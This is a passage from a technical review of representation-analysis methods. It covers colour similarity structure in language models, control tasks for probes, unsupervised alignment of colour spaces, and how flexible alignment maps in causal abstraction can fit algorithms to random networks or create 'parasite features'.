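The recording method can affect which map between brains predicts best, and therefore which inter-animal transform class researchers estimate. In mice, a map that roughly undid and then reapplied the neurons' activation function predicted other animals' responses better than ridge regression did. In people, it brought no noticeable benefit, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to reveal the effect.

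For structuralists, these results leave open whether people share a neural similarity structure. Ridge regression, the best map between human brains in these tests, can change which stimuli are nearest to each other. If predicting one person's brain from another's requires such a map, their measured similarity structures may differ even where their judgements agree. But voxels sample neurons unevenly, which could make measured distances differ between two brains with the same structure. Finer recordings could help decide between these explanations. If people share a structure, rotations should then predict one brain from another almost as well as ridge regression does. If ridge regression still predicts much better, either the measured neural distances are not the ones that determine how similar things look, or people's experiences differ more than we can tell from their judgements.

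## Colour space in language models, and control tasks for probes

A language model trained only on text receives no visual input, but its training data includes a vast number of sentences that mention colours. If its activity has the structure of human colour space, that structure must come either from the way people write or from the analysis.

### Colour words and colour chips

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared language models' vectors for 18 one-word colour terms with the positions of colour chips in CIE L\*a\*b\*, the space from which Brouwer and Heeger chose their hues. They used RSA and fitted a linear map between the vectors and the positions. They found a significant correspondence with both methods, using shuffled data as the control. Warm colours matched better on average than cool ones.

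With the linear map, the language models BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.74 to 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Vectors made by counting which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72. Most of the structure recovered by the map is therefore available from such counts, without a neural network. That is still an interesting fact about English, if the structure really comes from the words.

It may come partly from the people who named the chips. To give each chip a vector, Abdou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the terms people used for it, weighted by how many people used each term. Suppose four chips have hue angles of 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°. Everyone calls the first chip red and the last one yellow. Two thirds of people call the 20° chip red, two thirds call the 40° chip yellow, and the rest choose the other name. A map fitted to the 0°, 20° and 60° chips will send the vector for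 "red" to 0 and the vector for "yellow" to 60. It will then place the 40° chip at 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 60 = 40, which is correct even though the map was not fitted to that chip.

This calculation works with any two linearly independent vectors. The vectors for "gravel" and "Tuesday" would give the same result, because the information about hue is in the naming percentages. The same could happen with 18 terms, since language models' vectors have hundreds of dimensions. Shuffling the chips' positions would not reveal the problem, because it would also destroy the link between names and hues. A better control would keep the naming percentages and exchange the vectors among the terms. The RSA result is safer, because it compares the terms' own distances.

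### Rotated colour spaces

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could name new colours from a few examples. They used 367 named colours, each with a code giving its amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. A prompt listed 63 codes with their names: the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 colours from one region of the space, such as the reds. The model then had to name a colour from outside that region.

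Many web pages list colour codes with their names, so a model could succeed by remembering them. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space by 90°, 180° or 270°. Each name then belonged to a different code, but all the distances between colours stayed the same. In a third condition, they assigned names to codes at random.

| Correct names for new colours | True codes | Rotated codes | Random codes |
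|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 model, first answer | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-3, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-3, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did about as well with rotated codes as with true ones, so memorised codes cannot explain its success. Patel and Pavlick suggest that it used the conceptual structure it had learned from text.

However, the much simpler rule of copying the name of the nearest code in the prompt would produce the same pattern, and it requires no knowledge of colour. An answer counted as correct if it contained part of the right name, so "red" was good enough for "deep tuscan red". Navy blue, for example, has the code (0, 0, 128). It is 127 units from pure blue, which appears in every prompt, and at least 135 from any colour in the red region. The rule would therefore give the answer "blue", which counts as correct. Rotation preserves nearest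 neighbours, so the rule would work equally well with rotated codes, but it would do badly with random ones.

Copying probably doesn't explain all of GPT-3's 23% score. Patel and Pavlick report that accuracy was lower but followed the same trends when they required the exact name, and a program that only copies could never produce a name missing from the prompt. Running such a program on the same prompts would show how much of the score depends on any knowledge of colour words.

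### Random labels as a control

The copying program is a null model for a prompt, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed one for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun, using the activity of ELMo, an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. A probe might succeed because ELMo represents parts of speech, or because the probe itself has learned which words are usually nouns.

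Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. For example, "cat" might always be an adverb and "quickly" always a plural noun. Since these tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
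|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large non-linear probe can also learn nearly any other tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

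Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

This explanation exposes a weakness of the method, since a high control score may reflect how clearly the network represents individual words as well as how much the probe can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags measure only the probe. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test there suggested the opposite.

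### The case for powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to weak probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing a network's activity R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) .$$

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before we see the activity, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, is never below H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words too.

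They accept an awkward consequence of their argument. If a language model gives every sentence a different pattern of activity, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the pattern, so the activity contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. We would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues instead compare a network's activity with a simpler function of it, such as a fixed vector for each word. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fixed fastText vectors in only 5 of 11 languages. BERT gave more information about grammatical relations between words in all 11, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty about those relations. They conclude that researchers should define how easy information is to extract, rather than argue about the size of probes.

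Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer such a definition. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the network's activity, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the cost of conveying the probe. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. With K possible labels, the first t₁ cost log₂ K bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block:

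$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1) .$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the true labels of block i + 1. If the activity has a simple relationship to the labels, the probe learns it from little data, and the labels in later blocks take few bits to encode.

Voita and Titov applied a second version of the measure, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, to ELMo's first layer. Their probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but describing the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. Without the network's activity, the tags would have taken about 5,200 kilobits. On the layer below, which gives each word a fixed vector, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description was longer (267 kilobits against 163). The real tags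 had the shorter description in all 10 probe settings tested on that layer, although the random tags had the higher accuracy in 8 of them.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the fixed word vectors with random ones, the probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length grew by 31%.

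### Testing the disagreement on a hue circle

We can test these three approaches on an example with a known answer. Suppose a probe must classify 100 evenly spaced hues as warm or cool, with the warm hues next to each other on the circle. As in the earlier example with eight hues, system A has two neurons that follow the cosine and sine of the hue angle, and system B has one neuron for each hue, so only system A contains a colour circle.

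Mutual information does not distinguish the systems. Both identify every hue exactly, so a sufficiently powerful probe can extract the answer from either.

A linear probe trained on all 100 hues also classifies them perfectly in both systems. But it can learn any random labels in system B, so its selectivity there is zero. In system A, the probe can only divide the circle with a straight line, which separates one continuous arc from the rest. This gives 100 × 99 + 2 = 9,902 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the probe fails on almost all random labels.

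Description length leads to the same conclusion. Specifying one of 9,902 labellings takes about 13.3 bits, whereas specifying a labelling in system B, where one hue's label gives no information about the next, takes 100 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right about information, but a claim about similarity structure concerns how that information is arranged, and the other two measures are more useful for that. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, find that the errors of Hewitt and Liang's control and Pimentel and colleagues' control differ only in irrelevant terms, and that the two methods largely lead to the same choice of probes.

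None of these methods shows that a system has the right distances. If we stretched system A's circle into a long ellipse, straight lines could still produce the same 9,902 labellings.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more careful version with two open-weight language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activity pattern from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Patterns from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among patterns from the same position. All 50 probes in the main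 analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

This control works well because it removes only the relation of interest and leaves the rival explanation in place. Swapping the vectors among Abdou and colleagues' colour terms would provide the same kind of control for the linear map.

### Matching colours without labels

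RSA and probes both assume that we know which items correspond. When we correlate two people's dissimilarity tables, we pair one person's red with the other's red. If we want to know whether the two people experience red alike, this pairing assumes the answer. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, therefore removed the labels and tried to recover the pairing from the distances alone.

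Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the pairing that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 \, \Gamma_{ik} \Gamma_{jl} .$$

D and D′ are the two dissimilarity tables, and Γᵢₖ is the weight of the pairing between colour i in the first table and colour k in the second. If i is paired with k and j with l, the distance from i to j should equal the distance from k to l. The algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution, so the researchers ran it many times from random starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They used the labels only afterwards, to count the correctly paired colours.

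This is much harder than getting a high correlation. Suppose that two people rate red, orange and yellow, with these invented distances:

| | Red–orange | Orange–yellow | Red–yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Second person | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The two sets of distances correlate at 0.93, but the correct pairing has a mismatch of 1² + 1² = 2 (counting each pair of colours once), and swapping red and yellow reduces it to zero. The method therefore makes the swap and matches only orange correctly.

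Kawakita and colleagues collected ratings of 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared groups. They repeated every comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

Between two groups with typical colour vision, the method paired 51% of the colours correctly on average, compared with 1.1% by chance. For 94% of the colours, the correct partner was among the five most likely. Between two colour-blind groups, the method paired 57% correctly. Between a typical and a colour-blind group, it paired only 3.8% correctly, although the tables in one such comparison correlated at 0.66. The colour-blind groups placed reds and greens close together, which probably disrupted the alignment.

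These results describe groups, and averaging could hide large differences between individuals. The team says in a University of Tokyo press release that it could not draw any conclusions about individual differences.

### GPT-4's colour ratings

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used the same 93 colours to test two language models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4. The models received pairs of colours as hex codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in six characters, and rated how different the two colours were on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged five rounds of ratings and compared them with the average ratings of all 426 people with typical colour vision. As baselines, they calculated the distances between colours directly from the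 colour codes and with a standard colour-difference formula based on CIE L\*a\*b\*.

| Compared with people's ratings | Rank correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIE L\*a\*b\* formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Distance between colour codes | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 paired 85 of the 93 colours correctly, while the CIE L\*a\*b\* formula paired only 4, even though its correlation with people's ratings was nearly as high as GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore not just calculating distances from the codes. The analysis is also unlikely to have produced the match by chance, since there are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours one to one. When GPT-4 received images of the colours instead of codes, the match was slightly worse but still high.

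GPT-4 was compared with an average over 426 people, which contains much less noise than the averages over 128 people that produced the 51%. GPT-4's 91.4% therefore does not mean that it resembles people more than they resemble each other. A fair comparison would align GPT-4 with the same groups of 128.

The baseline formula may also be too weak. Unlike rank correlation, the alignment method compares the sizes of the distances as well as their order. If people's ratings level off once two colours look very different, the formula could order the pairs much as people do and still fail to align. Passing its distances through a curve that levels off, fitted on other colours, would make it a stronger baseline to compare with GPT-4.

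Kawakita and colleagues tested GPT-4's answers and had no access to its internal vectors. The match shows that GPT-4 could predict human colour judgements, but it leaves open whether anything inside the network is arranged like colour space.

### Why symmetry defeats the method

Unsupervised alignment can also fail when two structures are identical. Suppose eight hues form the same regular octagon in two people's colour spaces. Each of the octagon's 16 rotations and reflections gives a mismatch of zero, so minimising the mismatch does not identify the correct pairing.

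A method that chose at random among the 16 pairings would match one of the eight hues correctly on average. The correct pairing gets all eight right, and the seven other rotations get none right. Four of the reflections have an axis through two opposite hues and get those two right, and the other four get none right. The total is 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 correct matches over 16 pairings. This average of 12.5% is the chance level for eight hues, so two perfectly matching octagons would score no better than unrelated structures.

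The method therefore could not have identified individual hues even from a perfect version of the ring in V4. A low matching rate is weak evidence of a difference unless we know that the structure is asymmetric. Kawakita and colleagues had evidence of asymmetry. They could align groups with the same type of colour vision with each other, so the distances between their 93 colours were enough to tell the colours apart, at least roughly.

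A high matching rate therefore helps structuralists, because it suggests the ratings come close to passing Kleiner's test for symmetries. But the researchers acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect people's concepts of colours. Like Hendren and colleagues, they treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences.

### Quality spaces as an indicator of consciousness

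Butlin, Long and colleagues, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposed judging AI systems by a list of indicator properties drawn from scientific theories of consciousness, an approach they developed further in 2025. One indicator is sparse and smooth coding that generates a quality space. Coding is sparse if only a few units respond strongly to each stimulus, and smooth if similar stimuli cause similar activity. No single indicator is meant to prove that a system is conscious, so we need to ask how strong this one is as evidence.

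As it stands, the indicator is easy to satisfy. The untrained layer that arranged six colours in a circle already has smooth coding, and raising the threshold at which its units respond would make its activity sparse too. If every conscious system and four out of five unconscious networks had sparse and smooth coding, finding it in a network would multiply the odds that the network is conscious by only 1.25.

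Requiring a match with human colour space would make the indicator stricter, but in the wrong way. Colour-blind people experience colours, yet their similarity structure did not align with that of people with typical colour vision. An AI system with experiences might have a quality space that differs even more. We also have good reason to expect a language model to match human judgements whether or not it is conscious, because it learned from what people wrote. The prompt in the GPT-4 experiment even began by mentioning people who described colours. GPT-4's success in matching human judgements should therefore hardly change our estimate of whether it has colour experiences.

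Kawakita and colleagues decline to conclude that language models are conscious. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen uses the same result to argue that if a language model can match our colour structure without experiencing colours, then matching structures cannot by themselves show that two people have the same experiences. A structuralist can reply that the comparison between people assumes both are conscious. On that view, structure determines which experience someone has but not whether they have any, so a quality space is a poor indicator of consciousness.

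The indicator would be more informative if it required the system to use the structure. In a model whose activity they can access, researchers could present colours as images and compare the internal distances with the model's own similarity ratings. They could then shift the activity for orange towards red and check whether the model rates orange as more similar to red, while its ratings of blue and green stay the same. An untrained network with the same architecture could have the colour circle but would fail this test, because its answers do not depend systematically on colour. A trained model that passed would have a quality space that guides its judgements, as Paßler and Doerig require, though it might still have learned that space from human descriptions.

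## Non-linear maps that fit an algorithm to a random network

An experimenter who wants to shift a model's activity for orange towards red has to know which change in activity counts as that shift, and researchers often train a map to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any invertible function, interventions can make almost any network appear to carry out almost any algorithm. In their experiments, even language models with random weights appeared to carry out the algorithm being tested.

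### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as steps that each compute a variable, then checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

In one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, hierarchical equality, the input is four items. The answer is "true" if the items match in both the left and right pairs, or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes one variable for each pair and then compares the two. The table shows an intervention that replaces the left variable of one input (the base) with that of another (the source).

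| | Items | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | Yes | No | False |
| Source | D E F F | No | Yes | False |
| Base with the source's left variable | A A B C | No | No | True |

The answer to both inputs is "false", but after the swap the algorithm's answer is "true". A network therefore can't pass this test by repeating its answer to either input.

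To make the same swap in the network, the researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activity into the same number of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the left variable. The intervention then has four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply φ to both activity patterns.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the left variable with the source's.
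3. Apply the inverse map, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into activity.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on held-out input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For hierarchical equality, guessing would score about 50%.

The usual way of finding φ is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. It adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, until the network gives the right answers on a set of training swaps. Sutter and colleagues compared three classes of map: no transformation, so that each variable has its own neurons; rotations, including reflections; and a reversible neural network, which can bend the space.

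### Why a layer can play any role

Sutter and colleagues' theorem says that some alignment map gives a perfect match between an algorithm and a network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we could with sentences or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activity pattern that leads to it without a tie.
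- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relabels the activity with a map that assigns each input a different number and sets every new coordinate to that number. This is possible because every input has its own activity pattern. In a layer with two neurons, for example, if the base gets the number 7 and the source gets 12, their new coordinates are (7, 7) and (12, 12). The first coordinate can stand for the left variable because the number identifies the input, and the input determines whether its left pair matches.

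After the swap, the coordinates are (12, 7). No input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which activity pattern they correspond to. We choose an unused pattern that makes the later layers output "true", as the algorithm requires, and do the same for every other combination. Each answer has uncountably many patterns, because a small enough change to a pattern with a clear answer leaves the answer the same. There are only countably many combinations, so we never run out of patterns.

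Here the map performs the whole computation, and to build it we must already know the algorithm's answer for every combination. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

The fifth condition matters when there is no swap, because the map and its inverse then cancel out. The network gives its ordinary answer, and no choice of map can correct that answer if it is wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy measures performance on swaps, so the experiments could go beyond the theorem and include networks that had not learned the task.

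Interventions are supposed to rule out structure that a system contains but does not use, but they fail here because the map determines what the intervention is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes a related gap in the formal theory: exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each variable.

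The same problem would affect the proposed test of colour space. An untrained network might have the colour circle in one layer and be able to output any similarity rating. An arbitrary invertible map could then send "orange, shifted towards red" to whichever pattern makes the network rate orange as closer to red. The network would pass the test even though it doesn't use the circle to produce its ratings. To prevent this, the experimenter should define the shift from the activity alone, before looking at any ratings. For example, the shift could be a step along the straight line from the pattern for orange to the pattern for red.

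### Small networks with known algorithms

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used a network with three layers of 16 units, which solved hierarchical equality more than 99% of the time. When the map was a rotation, accuracy on swaps fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might infer that the two equality variables are easy to find early in the network and harder to find later. But the non-linear map scored close to 100% in every layer, which removed the difference between layers. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex map scored over 80%.

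Another algorithm for the same task copies the first item into a variable, then computes the answer in one step. No class of map scored much above 50% with this algorithm. The non-linear map fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it stayed below 55% even on those swaps. To check whether the network had lost the information, Sutter and colleagues ran it on 1.28 million random inputs and found that no two produced the same activity. They conclude that the map was probably too small to fit such a complicated function. A real non-linear map is thus much less flexible than the ones in the theorem.

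A high score on a trained network could still be correct, since the network might use the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. Algorithm P checks the middle pair together with each outer pair and answers "true" if either check succeeds. Algorithm Q first checks whether either outer pair matches, then checks whether the middle pair does too. P and Q always give the same answer but compute different intermediate variables.

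| Scores in the second layer | Rotation, algorithm P | Rotation, algorithm Q | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to use P | Perfect | About 75% | Almost no difference between P and Q |
| Network trained to use Q | About 65% | Perfect | Perfect for both |

This is the clearest evidence that the non-linear test is too easy, because we know which algorithm each network was trained to use. Rotations identified the correct algorithm both times, but the non-linear map gave nearly the same score to an algorithm the network had not learned.

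### Random language models and new names

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", where the answer is "Ana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. If we replace its value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change to "Ben".

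Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the non-linear map reached perfect accuracy on models of all four sizes when their weights were random. Its accuracy on the two smallest models was lower after training than before.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers fit the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers fit perfectly only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The simpler maps thus fit better as the model learned, while the eight-layer map fit about equally well whether or not the model had learned anything.

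Newman's theorem also proves that a suitable relation exists by pairing things off freely, but his relation makes no predictions that could fail. Here, the map also worked on sentences that were absent from its training data. This might seem to rule out memorisation, but the sentences in the training and test sets used many of the same names. When Sutter and colleagues separated the names as well, the results for the 410-million-parameter model changed:

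| | Random weights | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear map, new sentences with familiar names | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Linear map, new sentences with familiar names | Far from perfect | Near-perfect |
| Non-linear map, new names | Fails | Perfect |
| Linear map, new names | Fails | Fairly high |

This is probably because the map has to learn which activity patterns make the random later layers rank "Ana" above "Ben". It can learn these patterns for names in its training data, but they are little help in finding the patterns for other names. In the trained model, the later layers already process names in a general way, and the map can use that.

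Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction. Their result also shows that it matters how the held-out data differ from the training data. The algorithm is supposed to work for any two people, so new names test the claim much better than new sentences about the same people.

### Are linear maps the answer?

Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma in their results, because linear maps may miss variables that a network represents non-linearly, while unrestricted maps find variables in any network. As with probes, there is no agreed way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the linear scores were closely related to the model's learning, but they admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task,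 so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss the same choice in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They connect it to which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm, and argue that settling this requires being clear about what representations do in computational explanations. They also note that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realised a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations. On that evidence, researchers of large language models would have missed little by using only linear maps, but a linear map can also fit an algorithm to a network that does not use it.

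### The inert gender neuron

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and its later layers cannot exploit the neuron in Paßler and Doerig's sense. But an alignment map can make it seem that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

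To see how, suppose that the neuron's activity is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Suppose also that the model has a direction for number, with the value −1 for singular subjects, and that it chooses a plural verb above 0.5 and a singular one below −0.5. A map that rotates these two axes by 45° mixes them into one new coordinate. Swapping this coordinate changes both gender and number:

| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
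|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −1 | Singular |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −1 | Singular |
| Base after a swap with a rotation | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| Base after a swap with a map that first doubles the gender axis | 0 | 1 | Plural |

In the last row, the change in output comes entirely from the number direction, and the gender neuron only determines when the map changes that direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, with a causally unrelated steering direction, which changes the output.

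Let k be the shift in number for each unit of difference in gender. The two sentences differ by 2 in gender, so 2k must exceed 1.5 to make the verb plural. If the neuron also varies by 0.1 between different masculine subjects, then 0.1k must stay below 0.5, or swapping one for another could change the verb. Any k between 0.75 and 5 therefore works. A rotation cannot raise k above 0.5 here, but a linear map can give it any value. If the neuron ranged from −2 to 2, the difference in gender would be 4, and a rotation would be enough.

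Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An invertible linear map can combine a discriminative and a steering direction whenever the two classes of input are far enough apart and the inputs within each class are similar enough. Rotations can also do this under stricter conditions. Ordinary models often have directions that separate inputs by some property irrelevant to the task, even though they don't have neurons without outgoing connections.

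### Agreement, addition and sentiment

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real language models. They used a map that rotates the whole activity pattern and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

In the first task, they trained the map to make Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, use singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. No competent model follows this rule, yet swaps on held-out sentences strongly changed the verb, and did so more than with rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the more flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT2-medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the map to rotations does not always prevent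 the problem.

The second task is more worrying because researchers had proposed its algorithm as a serious hypothesis. In a benchmark for interpretability methods, they suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers might have a variable for carrying a one. For 27 + 64, this variable is "yes" and the answer is 91. If we replace it with the "no" from 18 + 11, the answer should become 81. Researchers using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of these sums. The more flexible map seemed to reveal it, but further checks suggested that it was parasitic.

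As a check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained versions of the map to use the same difference between inputs to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9, even though carrying a one changes a sum by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps, so success at changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable.

They also removed the two dimensions that the map found. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems to depend very little on these dimensions, although other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for one that has been removed.

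The third check compares where inputs lie with what the later layers do. The researchers moved activity to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. For both suspected parasites, the two classes of input were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. The gender example shows the same pattern because "the man" and "the woman" differ in gender but both have −1 on the number direction.

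In another experiment, a map learned to make Llama judge the sentiment of a sentence by whether its subject was food or entertainment. Testing on new words would not have revealed that the map was imposing this rule on the model. The test set used different nouns and adjectives from the training set, yet swaps still made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other. A model's directions for food and for sentiment apply to words in general, so a map that connects them can generalise well. The map fitted to the random Pythia model failed on held-out names because that model had no such general directions for it to use.

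### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount an earlier dispute about a similar case. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention combines a direction that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues considered such interventions unfaithful because they use activity that has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may lie partly along directions that don't affect later layers, so an intervention that changes activity along them is not automatically misleading.

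This objection does not apply to parasite features, because their discriminative direction may matter for some other task and their steering direction may be active in ordinary use. They are objectionable instead because they connect two directions that the model itself does not connect.

That makes it harder to prove that the feature the map found is parasitic. Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not define causal independence exactly, but they give two conditions, either of which they think is usually sufficient: the directions represent unrelated concepts, or moving along one does not affect how the other changes the output. Gender and verb number in English are clearly unrelated, but the carry and the tens digit are related, so the argument about addition depends much more on the other checks. Even if the feature is parasitic, Llama may still compute a carry and represent it non-linearly.

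## Vision and language models compared against shuffled pairings

Comparing two networks by the distances within each one involves no fitted map that could create the match. But such scores still have a chance level, and for some measures it rises with the size of the networks. This complicates the well-known argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that networks trained on different data, even on images and text, converge on one representation of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and captions are like two shadows of the same world, and a network that has to solve many tasks has fewer suitable ways to represent it.

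The main evidence comes from Wikipedia photographs and their captions. For each of 1,024 pairs, the analyst lists the ten nearest photographs in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model. The neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours common to both lists. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with vision models. They acknowledge that some kinds of data may limit convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

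### How width and depth raise the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Their main example is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y are the two networks' activity tables, with each feature's average subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|} .$$

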